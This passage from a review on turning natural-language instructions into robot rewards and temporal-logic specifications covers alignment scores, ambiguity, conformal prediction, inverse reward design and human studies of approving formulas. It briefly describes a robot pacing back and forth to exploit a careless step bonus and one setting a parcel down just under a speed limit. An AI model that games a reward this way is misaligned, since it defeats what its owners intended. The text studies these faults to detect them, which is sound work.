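Muslimani and colleagues propose a cheaper check called the *trajectory alignment coefficient*. A person compares examples of behaviour in pairs, and a program calculates which example in each pair earns more under the reward. If P pairs agree and Q pairs disagree, the coefficient is

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)),

where X is the number of pairs that tie only under the reward and Y the number that tie only for the person. Without ties, this is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, divided by the number of pairs. It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Scaling every reward by the same positive number doesn't change it, and neither does adding a potential, provided that the examples in each pair start from the same situation.

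In the paper's example, a car earns 10 for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driver who crashes one time in ten earns 4 on average, so the reward ranks this driver above a parked car, though most people would prefer the car to stay parked. The reward's ranking matches the person's on five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. A test drive might not reveal the problem, because a safe trip is still the best option under this reward.

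In the open corridor, the parcel robot can take the dry route, cross, or refuse. An owner who means "never" prefers the dry route, then refusing, then crossing. An owner who means "if you can" also prefers the dry route, but would rather the robot cross than refuse.

| Penalty *w* | Order under the reward | Score for "never" | Score for "if you can" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | cross, dry, refuse | −0.33 | 0.33 |
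| 5 | dry, cross, refuse | 0.33 | 1 |
| 7 | dry, refuse, cross | 1 | 0.33 |

Like the earlier comparison of full rankings, this check separates 5 from 7 without any boxes.

Two small studies suggest that the score helps designers. In the first, Muslimani and colleagues asked 11 practitioners to choose between pairs of rewards for an agent that looks for food and water. When the practitioners saw only the rewards, 65% of their choices were the reward that trained better agents, compared with 93% when they also saw the scores. A formula produced the "expert" ranking of 12 behaviours, so this study didn't test how well the method works when human rankings are inconsistent.

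*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes the second study, in which 11 practitioners adjusted the eight weights in a reward for landing a simulated spacecraft. This time one of the researchers had compared pairs of video clips by eye. Agents landed on the target 63% of the time with rewards from the six people who saw the score, and 20% of the time with rewards from the five who didn't. The standard errors were 18 and 20 percentage points, so the true difference could be much smaller. Even with the score, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average, which would have been impractical if each adjustment had required a training run.

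The method still needs examples of behaviour. Muslimani and colleagues got theirs from agents partly trained on a variety of rewards, because examples that resemble one another can hide a fault. With *w* = 5, for example, the careless bonus of 3 points for every step towards the desk put the dry route first, crossing second and refusing last. An owner who means "if you can" would choose the same order, so the reward gets a perfect score of 1. But pacing back and forth, which was not on the list, earned more than any of them. If the owner adds pacing and ranks it last, the score drops to 0.

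Few owners would think of pacing in advance, but a training run can reveal it because the learning algorithm searches for whatever behaviour gets the most reward. The owner can then add a recording of the pacing robot to the examples and use it to test later candidates for the same fault without training on each one.

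## When the instruction has more than one meaning

Most of the checks described so far start from one fixed reading of the instruction. A person writes the formula for "never", or marks the right route on a map, and a computer compares the reward with that reading. Compiler validators also start from a fixed meaning, but theirs comes from the definition of the programming language. English instructions have no such definition, which is where the comparison with compilers is weakest.

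### How an instruction differs from a program

Mensfelt and colleagues note that the boundaries of an informal language can be vague and depend on context. A translator can look up what a loop does in C, but not what "don't" requires of a robot in a blocked corridor.

Sometimes the grammar of a sentence allows two meanings. Fushimi, Serizawa and colleagues (2026), in *Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic*, study the instruction "Within 10 seconds, reach B or reach C while avoiding A". They translate it into signal temporal logic (STL), which adds time limits and measured quantities to the operators of LTL. If "while avoiding A" belongs only to "reach C", the formula is

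F[0,10] B ∨ (F[0,10] C ∧ G[0,10] ¬A).

If it belongs to the whole instruction, the formula is

F[0,10] (B ∨ C) ∧ G[0,10] ¬A.

A robot that drives through A on its way to B satisfies the formula for the narrow reading but breaks the one for the wide reading. Words like "every" and "a" create similar ambiguity. Aruta et al. (2026), in *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs*, give the example "Every agent can prevent a breach". This could mean that each agent can prevent some breach, which may differ between agents, or that all of them can prevent the same one.

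Vague words can have too many readings to list. Suppose the owner of the parcel robot adds "and put it down gently". A basic condition in STL is true when some measured number is above zero, so the translator might write 0.2 − v > 0, where v is the parcel's speed in metres per second when it touches the desk. Nothing in the instruction justifies choosing 0.2 over 0.1 or 0.3, and the right limit depends on whether the parcel contains books or glasses. If the reward also penalises delay, the robot will tend to put the parcel down at just under whatever limit the translator sets.

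Other sentences are clear only to someone who knows the system. *NeuroNL2LTL* (Quansah and Bonnah, 2026) gives the example of a requirement that a sensor must eventually calibrate after detecting an obstacle. The formula has the form "always, if this happens, then eventually that happens", but a translator can't fill in the two events without knowing which symbol stands for which. The paper's system receives a list of these meanings with each sentence. Even so, only 28% of its formulas were equivalent to the reference, although 86% passed an automatic check that each formula could be satisfied and could also be broken. About two thirds of the formulas that passed therefore weren't equivalent to the reference.

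People also leave out details they expect the listener to fill in. The parcel instruction has no deadline, but the parcel's owner would not be happy if it arrived next year. Fushimi and colleagues list sentences without explicit times among those their translator can't yet handle in a principled way.

### Programs leave choices open too

The best defence of the compiler analogy is that programs also leave some behaviour unspecified. For example, C doesn't fix which function runs first in f() + g(), so a validator accepts any output that the source allows. It could likewise treat an ambiguous instruction as a source that allows several behaviours.

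But the C standard lists the choices it leaves open, so a validator can tell one of them from a mistake. English has no such list, and nothing in "don't go over the wet floor" shows that it can be read two ways.

An open choice is also different from an ambiguity. A programmer who writes f() + g() has to accept either order of evaluation. The owner of the parcel robot means only one thing, and on a blocked day will accept either refusing or crossing, but not both. A validator that allowed both would approve penalties of 5 and 7 for every owner, even though one of the two is wrong for each owner.

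When an instruction has more than one meaning, a checker can't require every acceptable translation to be equivalent to it. If the instruction could mean "never" or "if you can", the formulas for those two readings can't both be equivalent to it, because they aren't equivalent to each other. The checker instead needs a set of readings and a rule for what to do when they conflict.

### Listing the readings

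Fushimi and colleagues built a translator that returns such a set. A parser first produces up to 40 grammatical analyses of the sentence, each with a score. Fixed templates turn each analysis into a formula, for example by replacing "while" with ∧. The program then merges formulas that are the same after rewriting and adds up their scores, so a sentence with many analyses may produce only one formula.

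The translator returned exactly the readings the researchers had found by hand for 12 test sentences, which had between one and five readings each. The researchers also asked ChatGPT to list the readings of the five ambiguous sentences, and it found 11 of 14. It missed both readings of an instruction to reach B and then C while avoiding A. One of its formulas required the robot to avoid A only after arriving at C, so the robot could have driven through A on the way to C.

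The scores are less useful than the list. For the instruction about B or C, the narrow reading gets 68% and the wide one 32%, but Fushimi and colleagues note that these figures reflect the parser's preferences. They don't measure what people mean. On their most complicated sentence, the two leading readings are almost tied, at 50% and 48%.

The method would also miss the ambiguity in the parcel instruction. The instruction has the same grammatical structure whether it means "never" or "avoid it if you can", so a translator that finds readings through grammar would return only one formula. To find the other, somebody has to think of a situation where the two readings differ, such as a blocked corridor.

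### Pick the likeliest, satisfy all, or ask

Once a translator has a list of readings, it can pick the most likely one, look for behaviour that satisfies all of them, or ask the user. The table shows what each reading of the parcel instruction accepts, assuming that an owner who means "never" would rather have no delivery than a wet robot.

| Reading | Dry route open | Dry route blocked |
|---|---|---|
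| "Never" | dry route | refuse |
| "Avoid it if you can" | dry route | cross |
| Both at once | dry route | nothing |

When the dry route is open, all three policies send the robot along it, so asking the owner which reading they meant would only waste their time. If the route is blocked, no behaviour satisfies both readings, so no reward can refine both.

Satisfying every reading works better when the readings overlap. In the example with B and C, any route that obeys the wide reading also obeys the narrow one. Shah, Li and Shah (2019), in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)*, studied how a robot should act on a set of formulas with probabilities. Their *minimum regret* policy scores a behaviour by adding the probability of each formula it satisfies and subtracting the probability of each formula it breaks.

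*Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (2020) illustrates this with a robot that sets a table. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the robot only has to place the bowl and leave the fork alone, and a 30% chance that it must also place the plate before the bowl. Placing only the bowl scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. Placing the plate and then the bowl satisfies both formulas and scores 1.

Shah and colleagues tested several policies on a robot arm that placed eight objects, three of which had to go down in a fixed order because they stack. A program had inferred 25 possible formulas from 30 demonstrations, and the correct one was only the fourth most likely. The most likely formula left out one of the ordering rules, and a robot that followed it broke the rules in 8 of 20 runs. With the minimum-regret policy, the robot broke none, but it was less flexible. In 20,000 simulated runs, the minimum-regret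 policy used 1,962 different orders and made 3 mistakes, while a policy that considered only the three most likely formulas used 4,882 orders and made 13 mistakes.

When two readings conflict outright, minimum regret does no better than picking the more probable one. Let *p* be the probability that the parcel robot's owner means "never". On a blocked day, refusing scores p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 and crossing scores 1 − 2p, so the robot follows whichever reading is more probable. Counting satisfied formulas can be worse. In one example from Shah and colleagues, two formulas with a combined probability of 20% are compatible with each other but not with a third, which has a probability of 80%. A robot that satisfies as many formulas as possible ignores the third. Under this rule, a translator could change the robot's behaviour just by splitting one reading into two versions.

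None of these scores account for how bad a mistake would be. Suppose we assign a loss of 500 to a soaked motor and 5 to an undelivered parcel, and there is a 30% chance that the owner means "never". The expected loss is 0.3 × 500 = 150 for crossing and 0.7 × 5 = 3.5 for refusing. The robot should therefore refuse, even though "if you can" is the more likely reading. It should cross only if the probability of "never" is below about 1%.

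Asking the owner is better still if the penalty for interrupting them is less than 3.5. The robot violates neither reading of the instruction while it waits, because it is still dry and can still deliver the parcel.

### Asking only when the translator is unsure

A translator that asked about every instruction would soon annoy its users, so it needs a rule for when to ask. ConformalNL2LTL, the system by Sundarsingh and colleagues, has a rule that comes with a statistical guarantee. It builds a formula one symbol at a time, and each symbol is the answer to a question put to a language model:

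1. GPT-4o answers the question ten times. The program discards answers in the wrong format, merges near-synonyms and calculates each answer's share of the total.
2. The program keeps every answer whose share reaches a threshold. These answers form a *prediction set*.
3. If the set contains one answer, the program adds it to the formula and moves on to the next symbol.
4. If the set contains several answers, a second model, DeepSeek v3, answers the same question. The program keeps only the answers that are in both models' prediction sets.
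5. If several answers still remain, the user chooses one. If none of them is right, the user stops the translation, which counts as a failure.

In a small example, the model makes five attempts to name the object that the robot should pick up. It answers "red box" twice, and "red package", "green bottle" and a badly formatted phrase once each. After the program discards the bad phrase and merges "package" with "box", the shares are 75% for the red box and 25% for the green bottle. The program would keep only the box at a threshold of 30%, but at 20% it would keep both and consult the second model.

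The threshold comes from *conformal prediction*, a method that uses solved examples to decide how many answers to keep. For each of 200 tasks with known correct formulas, the researchers found the lowest share that either model gave to the correct answer at any step. For a target of 95%, the threshold is the tenth lowest of these 200 numbers.

If a new task comes from the same source as the 200, its own lowest share is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking. It therefore has a chance of at least 191 in 201, or about 95%, of reaching the threshold. When it does, every prediction set contains the correct answer, so the program or the user can choose it. Sundarsingh and colleagues write the guarantee as

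P(φ ≡ ξ) ≥ 1 − α,

where ξ is the instruction, φ is the formula and α is the failure rate that the user will tolerate. The probability is over tasks drawn at random from the same distribution as the solved examples.

The table shows the results for three targets.

| Target | Correct formulas | Steps with help from the user | Formulas with help from the user | Formulas with help, without the second model |
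|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 94.44% | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| 97% | 96.77% | 0.279% | 2.5% | 36% |
| 99% | 99.24% | 0.378% | 4% | 36.5% |

The second model removes most of the questions. In a separate test on 182 tasks, taking GPT-4o's most frequent answer at each step produced a correct formula 87.4% of the time, without help from a second model or a user.

### What the guarantee assumes

Somebody has to write correct formulas for the calibration tasks, and users have to recognise the right answer. New tasks must also resemble the calibration tasks, which were about moving and delivering objects. When Sundarsingh and colleagues tried tasks such as relaying messages and answering people's questions, the success rate fell to 84.5%, against a target of 99%. The program asked for help at only 0.67% of steps, so most of the failures came without a warning.

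The method also assumes that each instruction has one right meaning, though it accepts different formulas that express that meaning. One instruction in the collection tells the robot to avoid region 5 until it reaches street 4 "while" delivering a pass from a house to an office. The researchers' formula lets the robot deliver the pass before it visits street 4, but another formula requires the visit first. They counted the second formula as an error because it didn't fit their interpretation. They acknowledge that translations may get worse if the user interprets such sentences differently from the person who supplied the calibration formulas.

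Suppose the calibration formulas treat "don't" as "never", and GPT-4o does the same in all ten of its answers. The prediction set then has one member, so the program asks no question, and an owner who meant "if you can" gets the wrong formula. The shares measure how consistently a model answers, and a model can answer consistently even when people read the sentence in two ways.

The guarantee also holds only on average over many tasks. A system that succeeds on 99% of instructions could still fail every time on one particular instruction.

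### Treating the written reward as evidence

A robot can also be cautious when nobody can answer a question. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treat a written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted, not as the definition of it. In their example, a designer expects a robot to meet only grass and dirt paths, and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava. The reward has no penalty for lava, but only because the designer never thought of it.

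The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environment they have in mind. Let w* be the intended reward, w̃ the written one and M̃ that environment. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β × V),

where V is the average value, measured by w*, of the behaviour that w̃ produces in M̃. The number β is larger for more careful designers. Bayes' rule then turns this into a probability for each possible intended reward.

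Suppose the parcel robot's translator considered only the open corridor and chose a penalty of 5 from the options 2, 5 and 7. Let β be 1, and suppose each option was equally likely beforehand to be the intended penalty. If the intended penalty is 7, writing 2 would make the robot cross, which is worth −1, while writing 5 or 7 would make it take the dry route, which is worth 2. The chance of writing 5 is therefore e² / (e⁻¹ + e² + e²), or 49%.

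| Intended penalty | True value of crossing | Chance of writing 5 | Probability after seeing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 11% | 10% |
| 5 | 1 | 42% | 42% |
| 7 | −1 | 49% | 48% |

The written 5 is good evidence that the intended penalty was not 2, but it is almost no evidence about whether the intended penalty was 5 or 7. The last column would be the same if the translator had written 7, because both penalties produce the same behaviour in the open corridor.

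Hadfield-Menell and colleagues combine this uncertainty with worst-case planning. On a blocked day, crossing could be worth 4, 1 or −1, while refusing is worth 0. The worst case for crossing is −1, so the robot refuses.

The result depends on the reference point used to measure value. If the robot measured every value relative to crossing, crossing would always be worth 0, and refusing would be worth −4, −1 or 1, depending on the penalty. The worst case for refusing would be −4, so the robot would cross. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noticed this and tried three reference points. The best was the typical behaviour in the environment the designer had in mind. For the parcel robot this is the dry route, which is worth 2 under every penalty, so the robot refuses again.

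In simulations, robots using this method drove over lava less often than robots that took the written reward literally, even when they had no sensor reading labelled "lava". Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier first sorted the terrain into familiar types. The literal robots did worse because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. For the robots using this method, the sorting made it harder to infer which rewards the designer might have intended.

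The same caution makes a robot avoid good surprises, such as a large pot of gold. If the owner of the parcel robot meant "if you can", the robot fails to deliver the parcel whenever boxes block the corridor. The method also needs a list of possible rewards that includes something close to the right one. For example, a list that contains only puddle penalties will not lead the robot to keep out of a meeting room.

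### From written rewards to spoken instructions

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their method to the way people interpret speech. "Some of the apples are red" suggests that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would normally say it. Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, extend the idea to language itself. In their simulations, speakers thinking mainly about one known situation tended to give instructions, while those thinking about unknown future situations tended to describe which things are good and bad. The listener in their model infers both what the speaker wants and how far ahead the speaker was thinking.

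An owner who looks down an open corridor and tells the robot not to go over the wet floor is probably thinking about that corridor as it is. So the wording is weak evidence about what the robot should do when boxes are in the way.

Two successors to inverse reward design collect more evidence from the designer. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has the designer write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats each reward as an observation. If the parcel robot's translator wrote one reward for the open corridor and another for the blocked one, the second would help distinguish 5 from 7.

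*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that chooses what to ask the user. In one example, Alice is designing an assistant that buys plane tickets. She dislikes overnight flights but forgets to penalise them, because the assistant happened to pick a good daytime flight when she tested it. The program offers her two rewards, one that would lead the assistant to buy a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to buy an $8 daytime flight. Neither is her favourite, but her choice of the $8 flight shows that she minds flying overnight more than paying $2 extra.

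In simulations, having designers choose among small sets of rewards led to better behaviour in new environments than ordinary inverse reward design, after as few as five questions. The simulated designers answered using the same formula the program used to interpret their answers, so real people may be harder to learn from.

The program could offer the parcel robot's owner two rewards, one that makes the robot cross the wet floor and one that makes it stay where it is, both with the dry route open. As with the earlier rankings of routes, the owner's choice would show whether they meant "never" or "if you can", without any boxes.

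## Asking people to confirm the translation

Only the parcel robot's owner knows whether "don't" meant "never", so the owner has to confirm the translation. People did poorly when researchers tested them on questions like "Is this finished formula right?", which is the obvious question to ask the owner.

### Approving a specification by reading it

For *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) recruited 62 adults from a pool of public volunteers and from research groups that work with formal logic. Each participant judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. Each case showed the players' positions and gave an STL specification for the blue team's movements. Blue wins by fetching a flag while avoiding the red players, who never move. Participants decided whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether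 no plan could satisfy it. This is a refinement check done by hand, because a good specification allows only winning plans.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the 60 specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always answered that a specification guaranteed a win could expect to score about 50%.

Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as English text with one condition per line, and some as decision trees. They liked the text best, but the format made no significant difference to accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols can't be the only cause of their mistakes. People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, though their scores varied widely.

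Participants usually said that a specification guaranteed a win, even when it allowed a loss. Siu and colleagues suggest that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found one. The parcel robot's owner could easily do the same with G ¬wet ∧ F desk, by picturing the robot delivering the parcel along the dry route. That route also satisfies the formula for "avoid it if you can", so the owner might approve either formula.

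Participants were also almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Those who knew formal methods were very confident in both cases, so an owner's confidence gives the translator little extra evidence that the translation is correct.

Siu and colleagues also examined 25 papers that described temporal-logic specifications as interpretable, and found that none had tested this on people other than the authors. Quansah and Bonnah have since made a similar claim for their translator, which explains each formula in English. They say this lets experts in other fields validate formulas without special training, and report that human evaluators found the explanations fluent, accurate and suited to the context. But people can understand an explanation and still approve a faulty formula, and the English version didn't help the capture-the-flag players.

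In a follow-up experiment, *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to make people think harder before answering. They gave 55 people a simpler game with two possible answers, so guessing would be right half the time. One group just answered. The other two groups had to draw three winning paths that fitted the specification before approving it, or one losing path that fitted it before rejecting it. For one of these two groups, a program also checked that the paths fitted.

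| Group | Average accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Draw paths | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Draw paths, with a program checking them | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant, and the averages leave out eight people who gave up. Accuracy also didn't differ significantly between good and faulty specifications this time, so people's tendency to approve may depend on how the question is set up.

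The drawings suggest why the extra work helped so little. People who wrongly approved a faulty specification were more likely to have drawn paths that fitted it than people who rightly rejected it. They understood the specification well enough to follow it but didn't notice what else it allowed. One participant instead imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, which amounts to searching for a counterexample. A computer can do that search much faster, and Hurley and colleagues suggest having a program find such edge cases and show them to the person.

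Having owners write the formula themselves would be even less reliable. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) tested students in a university logic course and researchers who had used LTL before. The table gives the share of wrong answers.

| Group | Putting a formula into English | Putting English into a formula |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
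| 11 students from a later year | 24% | 47% |

Greenman and colleagues had picked questions that people had trouble with in an earlier round, so people would probably do better on ordinary formulas. The most common mistake in writing formulas was leaving out "always". For the parcel robot, that mistake gives ¬wet ∧ F desk, which requires the robot to be dry only at the start, so it may cross the puddle on its second step. When reading formulas, many students thought that "x until y" could be true even if y never happened.

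The groups also judged whether a particular sequence of states satisfied a formula. Greenman and colleagues identified a misconception in about one in eight of the first class's answers and in 4 of the researchers' 116. These figures include only recognised misconceptions, not all wrong answers, so they aren't directly comparable with the table, but they suggest that a single concrete case is easier to judge than a whole formula.

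### Judging one case at a time

A person can confirm a translation by judging examples instead of reading a formula. *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) presents TiCoder, a system that does this with programmers. A language model writes several candidate programs and several tests for a request. TiCoder runs every test on every program, picks a test on which the programs disagree, and asks the user whether its result is right. It then discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

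Lahiri gives the example of a request to find the shared elements of two lists. TiCoder first asks whether [1, 2, 3] and [2, 3, 4] should give [2, 3], and the user says yes. It then asks whether [1, 2, 2] and [2, 2, 3] should give [2, 2], and the user says no. The second answer shows that the user wants each shared number only once, without the user having to think of the words "set" or "multiset". TiCoder therefore drops the programs that keep repeats.

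Fakhoury and colleagues tested the method on 15 programmers, most of them PhD students. In each of three small tasks, the programmers looked for the one correct program among five that a model might have written. For one task, they saw all five programs straight away. For another, they first gave yes-or-no answers to two tests, and for the third, they first supplied the right output for two tests. Correct answers to the tests left three or four programs to choose from.

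| Method | Correct | Average time | Reported mental workload (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| See all five programs | 40% | 328 seconds | 45 |
| Answer yes or no first | 84% | 284 seconds | 28 |
| Supply the outputs first | 64% | 254 seconds | 30 |

The improvement from 40% to 84% was statistically significant, but the improvement to 64% was not. Both kinds of question significantly reduced the workload, but the differences in time could be due to chance.

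One task was to find the smallest number, counting from 0, that is missing from a list. For [1, 2, 4, 6] the answer is 0. Everyone who saw 0 as the proposed answer accepted it, but half of those who had to supply an answer wrote 3. Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if the model had proposed it, so some of the advantage of yes-or-no questions may come from the model having already worked out the right answer. In another task, however, both proposed outputs were wrong, and everyone who saw them rejected them.

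Users will often need to reject a proposal. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (2022), an earlier paper on TiCoder, reports that the first test TiCoder showed matched what the user wanted in 61% of problems in one collection and 73% in another. A user who approves every test would be wrong in many of the remaining cases, and after a wrong answer TiCoder discards every correct program.

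Reward designers also benefit from concrete examples of behaviour. In a study by Muslimani and colleagues, practitioners chose better rewards and reported about a third less mental workload when they saw a score based on ranked examples.

### Choosing the question

A question is useful only if the answer rules something out. For each test, TiCoder counts the candidates that pass, |G⁺|, and the candidates that fail, |G⁻|, and calculates

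score = min(|G⁺|, |G⁻|) / max(|G⁺|, |G⁻|).

The score is 1 if the test splits the candidates evenly and 0 if they all agree. An even split removes half of the candidates whichever answer the user gives.

The same rule works for rewards if we use situations instead of tests. Here are four candidate penalties for the parcel robot on the three earlier maps.

| Situation | *w* = 2 | *w* = 5 | *w* = 7 | *w* = 20 | Score |
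|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry route open | cross | dry route | dry route | dry route | 0.33 |
| Dry route blocked | cross | cross | refuse | refuse | 1 |
| Small office, only a wet route | cross | cross | cross | refuse | 0.33 |

The blocked route has the highest score, so the translator should ask about it first:

"Boxes are blocking the dry route. Should the robot cross the wet floor and deliver the parcel, or stay dry and not deliver it?"

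If the owner chooses crossing, 2 and 5 remain, and the instruction rules out 2. If the owner chooses staying dry, 7 and 20 remain. A second question, about the small office, would decide between them, but it's worth asking only if the robot might work in a place like that.

The wording offers both outcomes because people who see only one may be inclined to approve it. Siu and colleagues similarly recommend having people pick the valid specification from several instead of judging one alone, though they haven't tested this. The owner should also be able to answer "neither", since they might want the robot to wait until somebody moves the boxes. In that case, none of the four penalties is enough, and the translator has to add waiting as an option.

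With only a few maps, a person can find the distinguishing case by hand. For larger problems, a solver can search for one, as SpotIt does for databases. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) applies the idea to temporal logic without using a language model to generate candidates. Its program lists every formula up to a certain size, sometimes millions of them, and keeps those that fit the user's answers so far. It then compares its current guess with another formula, finds a sequence of events that only one of them accepts, and asks the user whether that sequence is acceptable. Either answer eliminates at least one of the two. If no such sequence exists, the formulas mean the same thing, and the program drops the other formula without asking.

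In one example, a robot should follow every pickup with a delivery and not pick up anything else in between. When the program's guess lacks the second condition, it shows the user the sequence "pickup, pickup, deliver" for approval. The user rejects it, and the program switches to the other formula, which is correct.

Roy and Huang tested the program on 36 formulas with a simulated user who never made a mistake, and it found a formula equivalent to the correct one every time. It started with ten labelled sequences and needed an average of 6.2 more when any sequence of events was possible, or 2.5 more when the questions were limited to events that could happen in a given simulated environment.

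A version that compared each guess with only three rivals asked fewer questions, but in the simulated environments it stopped at a wrong formula in 135 of 320 runs. The researchers then checked each wrong formula against up to 60 examples of random behaviour, which exposed only 3 of the 135. An owner who watches the robot do its ordinary work is similarly unlikely to notice a wrong formula, because nearly everything the robot does will fit both the right formula and the wrong one.

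Asking only about possible events reduces the number of questions, but the answers may not hold in a different place. In a simulated taxi world, the program couldn't distinguish "eventually deliver the passenger" from "pick up the passenger, then deliver them", because nobody can deliver a passenger who isn't in the taxi. That is harmless in the taxi world, but if the owner says that nobody ever leaves boxes in the corridor, the translator has no reason to ask about them, and how the robot behaves the first time a box blocks the corridor will depend on which penalty the translator happened to choose.

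### Candidates that nobody generated

If every candidate encodes "don't" as "if you can help it", they all cross on the blocked map, the score is 0, and the owner never gets the question. The requests for help in ConformalNL2LTL have the same weakness because they depend on the language models' uncertainty. A translator can partly avoid this by writing candidates for different readings, for example by adding one very large penalty to the list.

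Listing every formula also helps, but only for events that somebody has named. If the named events cover only wet floors and desks, the program can't generate a question about the meeting room on the way. Roy and Huang's program also assumes that the right formula is within its size limit.

Users can sometimes explain in their own words what the candidate formulas lack. Roy and Huang let their simulated user name the kind of error, such as a missing event or events in the wrong order. Correct hints reduced the number of questions by up to 16%. Wrong hints did no harm when the program used them only to decide which rival formula to compare first, but when it used them to exclude formulas, it found the right one in only 74 of 100 runs without a simulated environment. It therefore seems safer to use explanations to choose questions, and to exclude formulas based only on judgements about concrete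 cases.

### Preferences that form when somebody asks

An owner may never have thought about boxes before being asked about them. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, study a related problem that arises when people teach a robot by demonstration. A person shows a robot arm how to carry a cup of coffee and concentrates on keeping it upright, so the cup passes a nearby laptop at varying distances. The robot can't tell whether the person doesn't care about the laptop or just wasn't paying attention to it.

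In their model, the probability of a demonstration τ is

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢθᵢφᵢ(τ)),

where φᵢ measures some feature of the movement, such as distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ is how much attention they paid to it. Only the product βᵢθᵢ affects the probability, so a person who doesn't care and a person who isn't paying attention produce the same demonstrations.

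The robot looks for relevant features that vary a lot between demonstrations, tells the person which ones it is uncertain about, and asks for new demonstrations. In a study with a real robot arm, people gave more informative demonstrations after hearing this explanation than after watching the robot or receiving no guidance.

However, the explanation may also change what people want. Someone who had no view about the laptop may start to avoid it because the robot mentioned it, and their new demonstrations would look the same as those of someone who had cared all along. In the parcel question, "leave the parcel undelivered" could push an undecided owner towards crossing, and "risk soaking the motor" could push them against it.

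*Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) treats forming a preference as part of the process. Its system shows a person varied examples, helps them work out what they think in a step called "preference construction", and then asks about cases where it is still uncertain. A language model then scores behaviour using the whole conversation, including the person's reasons. Reasons could help with the parcel robot too, since an owner who says "stay dry, because the motor isn't waterproof" has also answered the question about the small office.

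The experiments with specifications and programs provide little evidence about this problem because the researchers told participants what to want. The capture-the-flag players received the rules for winning, and TiCoder's users received a description of each task. Qian and colleagues gave people a written specification, checked that they had read it, and had them judge videos of trained agents against it. TiCoder's 84% therefore measures how well people apply an intention that is already clear to them. An owner who is still making up their mind might give a different answer the next day.

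### How many questions people will answer

The first question usually helps most. In a test with simulated users, Fakhoury and colleagues measured how often TiCoder's top-ranked program was correct. With GPT-4-turbo on one collection of problems, the rate rose from 70% without questions to 81% after one question and 83% after five.

More questions also create more chances for a mistake. Roy and Huang's program needed about 16 labels without an environment. A person who judges each case correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others, has a 90% chance of getting two cases right but only a 44% chance of getting all 16 right. The program discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, so a single mistake can eliminate the right formula. Roy and Huang leave noisy answers and a study with human users to future work.

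*Large Language Models for Unit Test Generation* (2025), a survey, suggests comparing a few targeted questions with having developers approve every test, to see how much interruption is worthwhile. The same comparison would be useful for robot owners, who have less reason than programmers to put up with questions. A translator can avoid asking the same question twice by keeping the answer as a test. TiCoder returns the tests a user has approved along with the code, and the owner's answer about the boxes can likewise serve as a test. If the translator later changes the reward for delivery, a computer can check whether the robot still does what the owner chose on the blocked map.
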